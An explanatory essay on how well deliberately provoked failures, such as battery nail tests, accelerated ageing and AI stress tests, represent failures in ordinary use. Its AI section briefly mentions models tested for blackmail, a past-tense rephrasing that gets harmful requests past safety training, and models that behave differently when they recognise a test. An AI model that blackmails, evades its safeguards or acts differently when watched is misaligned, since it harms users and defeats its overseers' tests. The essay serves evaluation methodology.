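# Do deliberately provoked failures represent the failures that occur naturally?

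## What a provoked failure can be evidence for

A provoked failure is one that testers cause on purpose. They may damage a product, stress it far beyond normal use, plant a fault in it, feed it hostile inputs, place it in a contrived scenario or, if it is an AI model, train a flaw into it. A natural failure arises unintentionally from the way a system is ordinarily made, trained or used. Most testers who provoke failures care about natural ones and treat the provoked failures as stand-ins for them.

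Battery laboratories drive nails through lithium-ion cells, programmers plant bugs in working code, and AI safety researchers give models invented dilemmas to see whether they will resort to blackmail. The results may have little to do with ordinary use. Ferreira (2018), in *Battery Failure from a Materials, Electrochemical and Thermal Modeling Perspective*, described the abuse of battery cells as traditionally a laboratory curiosity, done for convenience and without accurately recreating real conditions. A convenient test can still be a good one, depending on what the tester wants to conclude from it.

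Reliability engineering distinguishes between a failure's mode and its mechanism. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", such as an engine that "does not start". Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), an entry now marked obsolete but still useful, describes a mechanism as the "process that leads to failure", which may be physical, chemical, logical or a combination. One mode can have several mechanisms. A car that will not start may have a flat battery, a corroded cable or an empty tank. A mechanic can reproduce the mode by disconnecting the battery, but will learn nothing from this about why batteries go flat. An open circuit in electronics can also have different mechanisms. The textbook *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials* lists both manufacturing errors that leave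 connections missing and corrosion that starts with moisture.

### Why testers do not simply wait

Some natural failures are too dangerous to wait for, and some take years to develop. The most common obstacle to studying them is that they are rare.

If a product's chance of failure per trial is p, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations. They credited it to Hanley and gave it for n above 30. For a surgeon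 who has done 300 operations without severing a bile duct, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 1 in 100.

For a fault that occurs once in ten million trials, the same rule requires about thirty million trials without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates that software that must fail no more than once in a billion runs needs three billion executions. Such low rates are not unusual. *Thermal Runaway Thresholds at Cell Level Affected by Chemistry, Capacity and State-of-charge* (Wang, Lin and Balasubramanian, 2026) gives the failure chance of a single battery cell as one in a million. At that rate, a laboratory would have to test about three million cells for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fail.

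Checking a repair takes just as much testing. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on software that does many things at once, gives the example of a bug that makes one run in ten fail. After a fix, the programmer needs 44 clean runs to be 99% sure that the fix had any effect. By the same formula, a bug that appears once in ten million runs would need about 46 million. The book recommends building a targeted test in which the bug appears far more often, so that fewer runs are needed. That reduction is the main argument for provoking failures in any field.

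The 3/n rule holds only when the trials resemble ordinary use. Ray and Thakkar derive their figure for inputs that testers draw at random from the mix that the software will receive in service. Thirty million landings in calm weather, for example, put no useful bound on the rate of crashes in a crosswind. A targeted test deliberately departs from ordinary use, so the tester gets failures to study but can't estimate from them how often failures occur in service.

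### Six claims

If a carmaker puts several cars in a cold chamber at −30 °C and some fail to start, the carmaker might want to make any of six claims about cars on the road.

- Possibility: a car of this model can fail to start because of cold.
- Cause: cars that fail in winter do so for the reason the cars in the chamber did, a battery that delivers too little current.
- Rate: one winter start in 5,000 will fail.
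- Ranking: this model fails to start more often than its rival.
- Consequence: the driver will suffer nothing worse than a wait for jump leads.
- Remedy: a larger battery, which cures the fault in the chamber, will also cure it on the road.

The chamber test is almost enough by itself to show that the failure is possible. It gives some support to a claim about the cause if cars that failed on real winter mornings are found to have the same weak batteries. It can't give a failure rate until somebody finds out how often owners try to start their cars at −30 °C. It is also weaker evidence for a remedy than it seems, since a larger battery will do little for the fleet if most real cars fail because of corroded cables. A test can get the cause entirely wrong and still be good evidence about the consequences. For example, disconnecting the battery shows whether the doors unlock without power, however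 the power was lost.

Ray and Thakkar use an airliner's terrain warning system to illustrate the difference between whether a failure can happen and how often it does. Automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground at which the warning sounds too late for a safe recovery. This establishes that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft across the fleet fly into that combination. Ray and Thakkar argue that the manufacturer can't just fix the fault and ignore the rate, because engineers often cannot modify a certified component without reopening its certification, and somebody must still establish the repaired version's own failure rate.

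It makes little sense to call a provoked failure representative without saying which claim it is evidence for. It is representative for that claim if it matches natural failures closely enough in the respect that the claim depends on.

### From failures in a test to failures in use

The rate claim has an exact form. Divide everything that a system meets in use into situations that do not overlap and that together cover all of it. Then

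natural failure rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises) × (chance of failure in it).

This is the law of total probability, and reliability engineers have based much of their work on it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calls the first set of factors by its standard name, the operational profile. The profile lists the probability of each class of input, with classes chosen so that the inputs within each are about equally hard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats every input as its own situation. The second factor is then 1 if the model gets the input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the failure rate is the combined frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong.

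A stress test measures the second factor only, and only in situations that its designers chose. Take two flaws in the same system.

| | How often the situation arises | Chance of failure in it | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare, extreme scenario | 1 task in 1,000,000 | 60% | 0.6 |
| A slight flaw in a common situation | 1 task in 10 | 0.1% | 100 |

The slight flaw in the common situation causes about 170 times as many failures as the dramatic flaw in the extreme one. But a tester who runs each situation a hundred times will see around 60 failures in the extreme situation and, nine times out of ten, none in the common one. A hundred runs without a failure are also weak evidence that the common situation is safe. By the 3/n rule, that result doesn't rule out a failure chance of up to 3% in that situation, which would mean 3,000 failures per million tasks overall.

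Rankings can reverse for the same reason. Suppose one car fails 30% of its starts at −30 °C and 0.01% of all others, while its rival fails 10% and 0.05%. In the chamber, the first car fails three times as often. But if one start in 10,000 on the road happens at −30 °C, the first car fails about 130 times per million starts there and its rival about 510. The chamber results are accurate for both cars, but they give the wrong ranking for reliability on the road.

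Stress tests can still help estimate natural failure rates, but testers have to account for how often the tested conditions occur naturally. Ray and Thakkar describe a small safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of inputs in their setting. They therefore know before testing any of these inputs that the overall failure rate cannot exceed 0.57%. They then test only inputs in this range, where a run is roughly 175 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input, and multiply the failure rate they find by 0.0057.

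This calculation depends on field data, the records of how a product behaved in real use, which may be sparse. *More Agents, More Reliable?* starts from a log of past inputs and gives each class a range of plausible frequencies instead of a single figure. The ranges narrow as the log grows, and any remaining uncertainty carries into the final reliability claim. This seems right, because a guess about usage makes the result uncertain even when the failure probability is precise.

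AI agents are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as email or a command line. An agent may try again after failing, so its chance of success on one attempt does not determine its chance over a series of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where the agent's success is the outcome that testers fear. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. Those results can support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, but the number of attempts this claim covers depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The claim holds for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the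 agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

Even these numbers assume that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone example in which the assumption fails. Every attempt succeeds if some hidden condition holds and fails if it does not. If the condition holds in 1% of cases, testing each milestone afresh gives a 1% chance of success, and multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both. The true chance is 1 in 100, because the agent passes both milestones whenever the condition holds.

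### How a stand-in misleads

Provoked failures can be a poor stand-in for natural ones. Some may never occur in ordinary use, because the situations that cause them do not arise. Testing can also miss failures that do occur in use, either because nobody tested the situation or because the flaw was too slight to show up in the number of runs the testers could do.

AI testing provides examples of both risks. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on scenarios that deliberately combined ambiguity, pressure to get results and the authority to act. It acknowledges that violations were more frequent in these scenarios than in routine use, where the three conditions seldom coincide. It justifies the scenarios on the grounds that the violation rate in its baseline chatbot setting was zero, and that a long run of good behaviour under easy conditions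 could make people overconfident. This is a sound argument that violations are possible, but it does not establish how often they occur in routine use, because the paper does not count how often the three conditions coincide.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people use AI models in so many ways that test designers can hardly anticipate every failure. In one of its examples, merely rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. A tester who wrote every request in the present tense would have missed this failure.

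The second factor can also be wrong when testers have copied the situation faithfully, because an AI model, unlike a car, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work on this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by the AI developer OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Even a realistic test may therefore underestimate the chance of failure in ordinary use.

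*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for inferring a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test: enough runs to tell a signal from noise, inputs that represent those of real use, and results that reflect a lasting property of the system, not just that it has learned to pass the test. Extra runs help with noise but don't correct for unrepresentative inputs.

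Psychologists worked through much of this in the 1950s for tests of people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe predictive validity as the agreement between a test score and an independent measure, taken later, of what the investigator cares about. Construct validity, in their account, concerns whether the evidence justifies treating a test as a measure of an underlying quality when no single outside measure can serve as the standard. A test can predict well without resembling what it predicts. In their example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but scores on a block test may predict something he does care about.

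For provoked failures, predictive validity is the direct check on claims about rate and ranking, because it compares test results with later field data. Claims about cause and remedy depend more on construct validity, because they require the test to have triggered the right mechanism. The direct check is not always possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews tests for properties such as a model's awareness of its own situation, leaves out the whole family of validity that includes predictive validity, on the ground that there is no established standard to compare the tests with. Without such a standard, testers have to show that the mechanism they triggered in the laboratory is the one that would cause failures outside it.

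## Lithium-ion batteries: nail penetration and internal short circuits

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes. The anode, usually graphite, coats a copper foil, and the cathode, a lithium metal oxide, coats an aluminium one. These foils, called current collectors, carry electrons to and from the terminals. A thin porous film, the separator, keeps the electrodes apart but lets lithium ions through. A liquid electrolyte, usually flammable, fills the pores. Manufacturers stack or roll up many of these layers inside one casing. In *A comparative study of commercial automotive prismatic Li-ion cells using nail penetration*, Kim, Seifert and colleagues measured separators only 10 to 15 micrometres thick in six types of electric-car cell.

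An internal short circuit is an unintended path for electrons between the two sides of a cell. *Safety Issues for Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2013), a white paper from the American product-safety organisation UL, explains how one can cause a fire. Current rushes through the path and heats the surrounding material. The hot electrode materials become unstable and react, releasing more heat. If the reactions produce heat faster than the cell can lose it, they sustain themselves, a state called thermal runaway. Pressure builds until the casing gives way, and the contents may burn when they meet the air. In a heating test described in Lele's *Thermal Runaway in Li-ion Batteries* (2021), a cell went into thermal runaway at about 200 °C and reached more than 1,300 °C.

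### How shorts form in use and under a nail

Keyser, Darcy and Pesaran (2016), in *Research Tool to Evaluate the Safety Response of Lithium Batteries to an Internal Short Circuit*, describe two ways a short can develop naturally. In one, a manufacturing flaw, such as a stray metal particle, gradually moves into a position where it connects the cell's positive and negative sides. In the other, poor design or charging outside the cell's limits deposits metallic lithium on the anode, which eventually strains the separator.

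A metal particle can cause a short without piercing the separator. Lele explains that the metal can dissolve at the cathode and plate out on the anode, where it may grow into branching spikes called dendrites. *Internal Microstructural Changes and Side Reactions Induced by Copper Impurity Particles in Lithium-Ion Batteries* cites work in which dissolved copper settled in the separator's pores and caused a short there. These processes take time, so a cell can pass its factory tests and fail after months of use. Darcy and Keyser, in *On-Demand Cell Internal Short Circuit Device*, cite experiments in which screening missed defects that became catastrophic only after more charging and discharging.

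In a nail test, a machine drives a metal nail through a charged cell at a set speed. The cell passes if there is no smoke or flame. The nail does cause an internal short, but by piercing many layers within a fraction of a second. The thick nail also conducts electricity well and absorbs heat, and the hole it leaves in the casing changes how pressure and temperature develop.

These differences don't all make the test harsher. Let V be the cell's voltage, Ri its internal resistance and Rs the resistance of the short. The current is V/(Rs + Ri), and the heat released in the short each second is the square of the current times Rs:

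P = V²Rs/(Rs + Ri)²

The heating power in the short is largest when its resistance, Rs, equals the cell's internal resistance, Ri. If Rs is much higher, little current flows, and if it is much lower, the current is very large but releases most of its heat elsewhere in the cell. The figures below are for an illustrative 4.2 V cell with an internal resistance of 30 milliohms.

| Resistance of the short | Current | Heat in the short | Heat spread through the rest of the cell |
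|---|---|---|---|
| 1 milliohm | 135 A | 18 W | about 550 W |
| 30 milliohms | 70 A | 147 W | 147 W |
| 3 ohms | 1.4 A | 6 W | 0.06 W |

The 1-milliohm short draws almost twice the current of the 30-milliohm short, but it releases only an eighth as much heat at the short itself, where a runaway is most likely to start. A short that draws more current can therefore be milder locally, even though it warms the whole cell much faster.

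Piercing several layers at once has a similar effect. If a nail makes a 30-milliohm short in each layer of a ten-layer cell, the ten shorts are in parallel, so their combined resistance is 3 milliohms. Together they release about 49 W of heat, or less than 5 W per layer, while a single 30-milliohm short in the same cell would release 147 W at one spot. This calculation assumes constant voltage and resistances, but in a real cell they can change within seconds.

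### What the nail test says about safety

The US Department of Energy funded the technology company TIAX to study the nail test. In *The Relationship of the Nail Penetration Test to Safety of Li-Ion Cells*, Rona, Hyung and colleagues (2013) tested cells in a closely controlled chamber and recorded each test with high-speed photography. Cells often exploded within 200 milliseconds of the nail's entry. In simulations, the temperature beside the nail exceeded 1,000 °C while material further away was still cool, so a sensor on the cell's surface would have detected the danger too late.

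The study also used the nail test to compare commercial cells with different cathodes. Cells with a nickel-cobalt-manganese cathode (NCM or NMC) went into violent runaway. The lithium cobalt oxide cell warmed mildly, and power-tool cells with a nickel-cobalt-aluminium (NCA) cathode did not run away either. Many engineers had expected NCM cells to be safer than lithium cobalt oxide cells, because the NCM material withstands higher temperatures before it reacts.

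Rona and colleagues concluded that nail tests give inconsistent results, are "easily gamed" and do not indicate how prone a cell is to thermal runaway in the field from a short that develops inside it. They reported that manufacturers had adapted both the test conditions and their cells to pass. They argued mainly that a nail causes runaway within about 200 to 500 milliseconds, through physical processes very different from those of a short that develops in use. This is good evidence against using the test to study the causes of failure, but weaker evidence that the test ranks cells wrongly, because the study did not compare nail test results with field failures of the same cells.

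The result also depends on how the tester uses the nail. Zhao, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *Insight Into Puncture-Induced Thermal Runaway in Lithium-Ion Batteries to Reduce Fire Risks*, found speeds from 0.1 to 80 millimetres per second across studies, with no standard protocol. In their review, the cell's charge and cathode chemistry matter most, and runaway is twice as likely above 60% charge. The nail's properties come next, with a short-circuit current 40% more likely for steel than for copper. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Numerically Characterizing Nail Penetration Testing for Safety Evaluation of Li-Ion Cells*, add the nail's diameter and entry point to these influences. They used a computer model because physical tests could not separate the influences well enough. In the model, a nail test and a real internal short had different outcomes.

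A cell can pass or fail a nail test depending on how deep the nail goes. A nail that stops after a few layers may cause only a brief short, while the same nail driven further would set the cell on fire. This is one reason researchers have tried to build a slower test.

### A smaller and slower nail

Sturm, Rheinfeld and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On The Impact of the Locality on Short-Circuit Characteristics* that, to replicate a natural short, a test short would have to arise at a single site, have low resistance, form gradually while the cell operates and be reproducible. They judged that no existing test met these requirements satisfactorily. Gradual formation is the hardest to achieve, because natural defects develop over a battery's lifetime and no safety test can run that long.

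Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Li-Ion Cell Internal Short Circuit and Thermal Runaway*, came closer to a natural failure by using a thinner, slower nail. They put a temperature sensor inside a steel syringe needle 1.27 millimetres wide and pushed the needle into a cell at about 0.02 millimetres per second. For comparison, they drove an ordinary 3-millimetre nail into another cell of the same type 2,000 times as fast. The ordinary nail went through the cell in under 0.2 seconds and caused thermal runaway almost at once. The slow needle took more than 100 seconds to cause runaway.

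During that time, the sensor in the needle's tip recorded three bursts of heat. The second passed 300 °C and the third 500 °C, well above the temperature at which runaway usually begins, but the tip cooled after each one. The cell's surface showed no obvious change until the runaway.

In further tests, each burst began when the needle touched an aluminium foil, which opened a low-resistance path from the anode to the foil and made the current surge. The thin foil then tore, contact worsened and the current collapsed. This repeated at deeper layers until enough heat had accumulated to cause thermal runaway. In cells with only one layer of each electrode, a needle entering from the copper side caused slow warming before the temperature jumped, while one entering from the aluminium side caused the jump immediately.

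Huang and colleagues warn that a tester who stops the nail at the first drop in voltage may get a false impression of safety. Their method is much better than a fast nail for studying how a short develops, but it still puts a metal rod through the casing. The needle moved at 0.02 millimetres per second, so after 100 seconds it was about 2 millimetres deep and had gone through roughly five sets of layers. The runaway therefore followed a series of shorts, whereas a natural defect may cause only one.

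A slow nail can still be useful for comparing cells. Kim and colleagues pushed a 1-millimetre needle into two cells of each of six types and counted the sets of layers it had pierced when thermal runaway began. The counts were similar within each type but differed widely between types. Cells whose cathode metal was about 61% nickel went into runaway after around 17.5 sets, and those with about 88% nickel after only four to six. Cell size and separator thickness made little difference. The paper gives the needle's speed as 1 millimetre per second in one place and 0.01 in another, which matters because speed strongly affects the result.

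Kim and colleagues then heated samples of the cathodes and concluded that thermal stability was the main factor in the ranking. Rona and colleagues had found almost no relationship between the two. The disagreement may come from differences in the nails or the cells. Kim and colleagues chose cells with similar safety features, while Rona and colleagues bought cells that could differ in more than their cathodes. Either way, a ranking from one kind of nail test may not hold for another, and neither study checked its ranking against fires in cells during use.

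### Shorts without a nail

In other tests, the casing stays closed while testers pinch a soft pouch cell or press a blunt rod into a cell until the layers inside deform and touch. In 2013, UL was developing an indentation test that tracked the cell's voltage and surface temperature and the probe's force and position. These tests avoid the hole and the metal nail inside the cell, but they still damage the separator by force from outside. Lele notes that the outcome depends heavily on the cell's structure and the separator's mechanical properties. A strong separator could therefore withstand a blunt rod and still let a dendrite through its pores.

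Testers can also insert the metal particle deliberately. UL describes a test from Japanese and international standards in which a technician opens a charged cell, places a nickel particle under the wound layers and then crushes the cell, without its casing, at a raised temperature. This creates a local short with a realistic contaminant. But the press forces the particle into place within moments, so the test skips the slow movement or dissolving of metal that happens in use. UL also objected to the danger to the technician. *Particle Contamination in Commercial Lithium-Ion Cells* (Grabow, Klink and colleagues, 2022) lists eight methods for imitating such contamination, which suggests that none is generally accepted.

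The most elaborate stand-in for a natural internal short is a device from NASA and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). It is a stack of metal discs insulated with a layer of wax, less than a tenth of a millimetre thick in total. The manufacturer cuts a hole in the separator while assembling the cell and fits the device into it. The cell then charges and discharges normally until a tester warms it to about 60 °C. The wax melts and soaks into the separator, the metal parts touch and the short begins. Darcy and Keyser report that this worked in about 80% of their cylindrical cells.

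A major advantage of the device is that testers can choose what the short connects. The two sides of a cell can meet in four ways: foil to foil, anode to cathode, anode to aluminium foil, or cathode to copper foil. Darcy and Keyser found that shorts through the cathode material were typically harmless, because the cathode conducts poorly, while shorts from the anode to the aluminium foil tended to be the most catastrophic. The heat formula offers a plausible explanation. The cathode's resistance is too high for much current to flow, and a foil-to-foil short has so little resistance that much of the heat appears away from the short. The anode's resistance lies in between, closer to the value at which local heating is greatest.

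Whether a safety feature worked also depended on the type of short. Shutdown separators have pores that close at about 130 °C, which stops the flow of ions and should end the short. In foil-to-foil shorts, the surface of cells with a shutdown separator reached about 120 °C and then cooled, while cells with an ordinary separator went into thermal runaway. But when the short ran from the anode to the aluminium foil, cells with either separator went into thermal runaway, and repeated tests gave the same result. A laboratory that tested only foil-to-foil shorts would have missed the shutdown separator's failure in the most dangerous type of short.

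Keyser and colleagues also used the device to test a supposedly non-flammable electrolyte. That electrolyte caught fire as the ordinary one did, and both cells exceeded 300 °C.

The implanted short still differs from a natural one. In Darcy and Keyser's design, its metal discs are 11 millimetres across, far larger than a microscopic particle. The short also starts suddenly, after the tester has warmed the whole cell. Sturm and colleagues point out that any such implant requires changes to the electrode layers, which may alter how the cell behaves. Testers also cannot add the device to a finished cell bought from a shop. Tests with the device provide good evidence about what happens after a particular short has formed, but no evidence about how often such shorts form.

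### The Sony recall

Sony's 2006 battery recall provides a partial check on these tests. Keyser and colleagues write that it covered 1.8 million batteries and that Sony concluded metallic defects were the cause. Darcy and Keyser, citing the magazine *Nikkei Electronics*, attribute the recall to shorts between the anode and the aluminium foil, the type of short that was most catastrophic in their experiments.

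Keyser and colleagues say that major recalls took place despite extensive quality control and standardised safety tests across the industry. They do not list the tests that Sony's cells had passed, and there is no particular reason to assume that a nail test was among them. Even in 2013, UL named only three standards that required penetration by a metal rod, all for vehicle batteries, and found that most standards had no test for internal shorts. The recall therefore shows that the industry's usual tests could miss a dangerous manufacturing defect, but not that cells which pass a nail test go on to fail in use.

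Darcy and Keyser note that recalls still happened after manufacturers had widely used shutdown separators for over a decade, as one would expect from their results with the implanted device. The recall improved later tests, and the Battery Association of Japan adopted the anode-to-aluminium short as its worst case. Many manufacturers also began to insulate exposed aluminium inside their cells.

### Assuming that one cell will fail

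The best defence of the nail test is that it lets researchers study what happens after a cell fails, whether or not the nail reproduces a natural short. Lele explains that some tests simply assume that one cell in a battery will go into thermal runaway for an unidentified reason, then check whether the fire spreads to the other cells and endangers people nearby. For this purpose, how the short began may matter little, provided that the cell burns about as fiercely as it would have done naturally.

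That assumption is reasonable because even a very low failure rate matters in a large battery. UL calls the rate of field failures very low but gives no figure. Suppose one cell in a million fails, independently of the others. A pack of 500 cells would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one that fails, and a million such packs would include about 500 with a failed cell. For crewed missions, NASA requires an assessment of what happens if a single cell goes into thermal runaway in any battery above 80 watt-hours.

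The trigger can still distort the result. A heater may also warm neighbouring cells, making the fire spread more easily than it naturally would. A nail hole lets gas out where a sealed cell would not have vented. A nail is a worst case only if it causes runaway, and it did not in two of the three cell chemistries that Rona and colleagues tested. If a battery stays cool because the nail did not set off the first cell, the test does not show that the battery can contain a fire.

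Standards deal with this by allowing several triggers. UL 1973, an American standard for stationary batteries and some vehicle uses, suggests triggers including heaters, indentation, nails, overcharging, metal contaminants and damaged separators. Lele reports that the standard recommends choosing a mechanism that is realistic for the intended use, and a cell positioned where its failure would be most likely to cause harm outside the battery.

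China's requirements are among the strictest. *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025), the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard GB 38031-2025, requires that a battery pack not catch fire or explode after one cell goes into thermal runaway, and that the vehicle raise an alarm within five minutes. Earlier rules aimed to give passengers time to escape. *Acting upon regulation GB38031-2025* (2025), a white paper from the engineering company AVL, lists the permitted triggers as heating, nail penetration and internal heating, and gives the minimum observation time as two hours. According to AVL, the rules have applied to new vehicle types since 1 July 2026 and will apply to existing ones from 1 July 2027.

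The Chinese standard also contains a new test that starts with something closer to ordinary wear. The tester fast-charges a cell from 20% to 80% in no more than 15 minutes, repeats this 300 times and then connects the terminals to create an external short. The cell must not catch fire or explode. AVL explains that repeated fast charging can deposit lithium inside the cell, one of the natural routes to an internal short. But the short in the test is outside the cell, so a pass shows that a worn cell can withstand a sudden heavy current. The 300 charges may be too few to show whether lithium deposits would eventually cause an internal short.

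## Accelerated ageing tests: when extra stress changes what breaks

Three hundred fast charges fit some of a battery's wear into a short test, but makers of other products often need to fit in far more. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, where engineers may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers usually solve this problem with an accelerated life test. They stress a sample of products harder than customers will, record when each one fails, and use these times to calculate how long the product would last in normal use.

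The simplest way to speed up wear is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, its median life would be about 10 months, assuming it survives the same number of loads at either pace. That assumption does not hold for every product. A toaster that never cools between slices runs hotter than it would in a kitchen, and some products deteriorate while they stand idle.

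If a product already runs all day, engineers raise the temperature, humidity or voltage instead. Heat speeds up chemical reactions, such as those that weaken an adhesive, and damp air speeds up corrosion. Extra voltage can speed up electrochemical reactions. It also puts more stress on the insulation, which then fails when it has deteriorated less.

*Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024) revisits a heat test of 200 capacitors, small components that store charge. The engineers had 300 hours for the test and used temperatures of 145 °C and 250 °C to estimate the failure rate over ten years at 50 °C. Ten years is about 88,000 hours, so each hour of testing had to represent roughly 290 hours of use.

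### The Arrhenius formula

The number of hours of use that one hour of testing stands for is the acceleration factor, AF. For heat, engineers usually calculate it with a formula that goes back to the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)]

Tuse and Ttest are the use and test temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the reaction that causes the failure, in electronvolts (eV). A reaction with a higher Ea speeds up more with heat. k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and exp is the exponential function. Arrhenius found in the late 1800s that the rate of a simple reaction at temperature T is proportional to exp(−Ea/kT). Dividing the rate at Ttest by the rate at Tuse gives the formula.

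Real failures seldom come from one simple reaction. Escobar and Meeker explain that the formula can still work if one slow step controls the pace of the whole process, but that engineers can rarely verify this completely.

The acceleration factor depends exponentially on the activation energy, Ea, so a small error in Ea can change it greatly. Escobar and Meeker describe a glued electrical part tested at 120 °C for use at 50 °C. Past experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, which gives an acceleration factor of 12.9 at 0.4 eV and 46.4 at 0.6 eV. The popular rule of thumb that every extra 10 °C halves the life of electronics may hold for one failure mechanism and be irrelevant to another (Electronics Cooling, 2017). For a memory device with an activation energy of 1.13 eV, going from 45 °C to 55 °C cuts life to less than a third.

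Manufacturers use the same formula to make claims about failure rates. In *Details of Reliability Calculations*, the chip maker Analog Devices assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV, so each hour of testing at 125 °C counts as 77 hours of use at 55 °C. The company multiplies the number of chips by the hours of testing and by 77 to get the equivalent hours of use, then calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from that total. When no chip fails, this is the 3/n rule with hours of use in place of trials. The 3 is replaced by a smaller number, about 2.3 at 90% confidence or 0.9 at 60%, because the company uses confidence levels below 95%.

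Suppose 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours without a failure. With an acceleration factor of 77, that is equivalent to 77 million hours of normal use, so the failure rate is at most one per 33 million hours, with 90% confidence. But for a failure mechanism with an activation energy of 0.4 eV, the factor is only 12, and the upper limit on the failure rate is more than six times as high.

### Two mechanisms in one product

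A hypothetical product can fail in two ways. Mechanism A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and causes failure after 500 hours at 125 °C. Mechanism B has an activation energy of 0.4 eV and causes failure after 5,000 hours at the same temperature. Customers use the product at 40 °C, so the acceleration factors are about 2,730 for A and 24 for B.

| Temperature | Hours until A causes failure | Hours until B causes failure | What breaks the product |
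|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C (test) | 500 | 5,000 | A |
| 105 °C | 2,300 | 9,300 | A |
| 85 °C | 13,000 | 18,400 | A |
| 65 °C | 88,000 | 39,600 | B |
| 40 °C (use) | 1.36 million | 118,000 | B |

Every product in the test fails because of A. The engineers measure these failures accurately and correctly calculate that A would take 1.36 million hours, or about 155 years, to cause a failure in use. But customers' products fail because of B after about 13 years, so the test has overstated the product's life more than elevenfold.

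The engineers might also get the right lifetime by luck. If they had assumed 0.7 eV for lack of better information, they would have predicted about 127,000 hours, which is close to the true lifetime. But they would still be wrong about what causes the failures, and so about how to prevent them. A redesign that eliminated A would make the product last ten times as long in the test without extending its life in customers' hands.

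Accelerated tests can also reverse the ranking of products. Suppose one product can fail only through A and a rival only through B. The product with B lasts ten times as long as the other in the test, but less than one-eleventh as long in use.

Extra stress can change what breaks wherever a test compares different materials. Kempe, in slides on testing solar modules for the US laboratory NREL, advises that acceleration factors should ideally not exceed 10, but accepts that tests would then take too long. He warns that above 100, the same test can represent very different lengths of use for different materials in one module. Escobar and Meeker quote a similar view from Evans, who thought factors of around 10 reasonable and much larger ones mostly "figments of the imagination". Evans's view seems too strict when the failure mechanism is well understood, but with factors in the hundreds, even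 a small error about what breaks matters.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) meant to estimate their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. Engineers tested the LEDs at six temperatures and two levels of current, and counted one as failed once its light fell to 60% of its original brightness. None got that dim during the test, so the engineers extended each LED's downward trend to estimate when it would fail. At the most severe setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mechanism had appeared. Including the results from that setting produced physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so the engineers had to leave those results out and fit the model again.

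Fortunately, the answer was absurd enough to expose the problem. A new mechanism that shifted the estimate from 10 years to 15 would have been much harder to notice.

### Other ways the extrapolation goes wrong

Meeker and Escobar warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (1998) that these extrapolations had "many dangerous pitfalls". Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos later also warned against extreme extrapolation, testing whole systems instead of components, and neglecting the time a product spends idle. The common difficulty is that extra stress does not simply make everything happen sooner.

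A test can miss a failure mode. Porter's *Wrong Method* describes valves that failed at one particular temperature but worked well at any other, hotter or colder, so testing them above that temperature would have hidden the fault. A test at one fixed temperature, or even two or three, would probably have missed it, leaving customers to find it.

Extra stress can also slow a failure mechanism. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* gives the example of plasma-filled bulbs, for which cold is harsher than heat. Escobar and Meeker mention copier components that last for more copies when the machine prints faster. A laboratory that ran such a copier at high speed to save time would overestimate how many copies its parts would last for in an ordinary office.

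Raising one stress may accidentally change another condition. *Accelerated Life Testing*, a paper on lead-acid batteries, reports that heating a cell from 25 °C to 60 °C while following the standard voltage instructions lowers the polarisation of its positive plate from 120 millivolts to 78. Polarisation is the extra voltage on the plate during charging, and it affects how fast the plate ages. The life calculated for 25 °C is therefore wrong, because the hot battery ages under different electrical conditions. The paper proposes holding the polarisation constant at every temperature.

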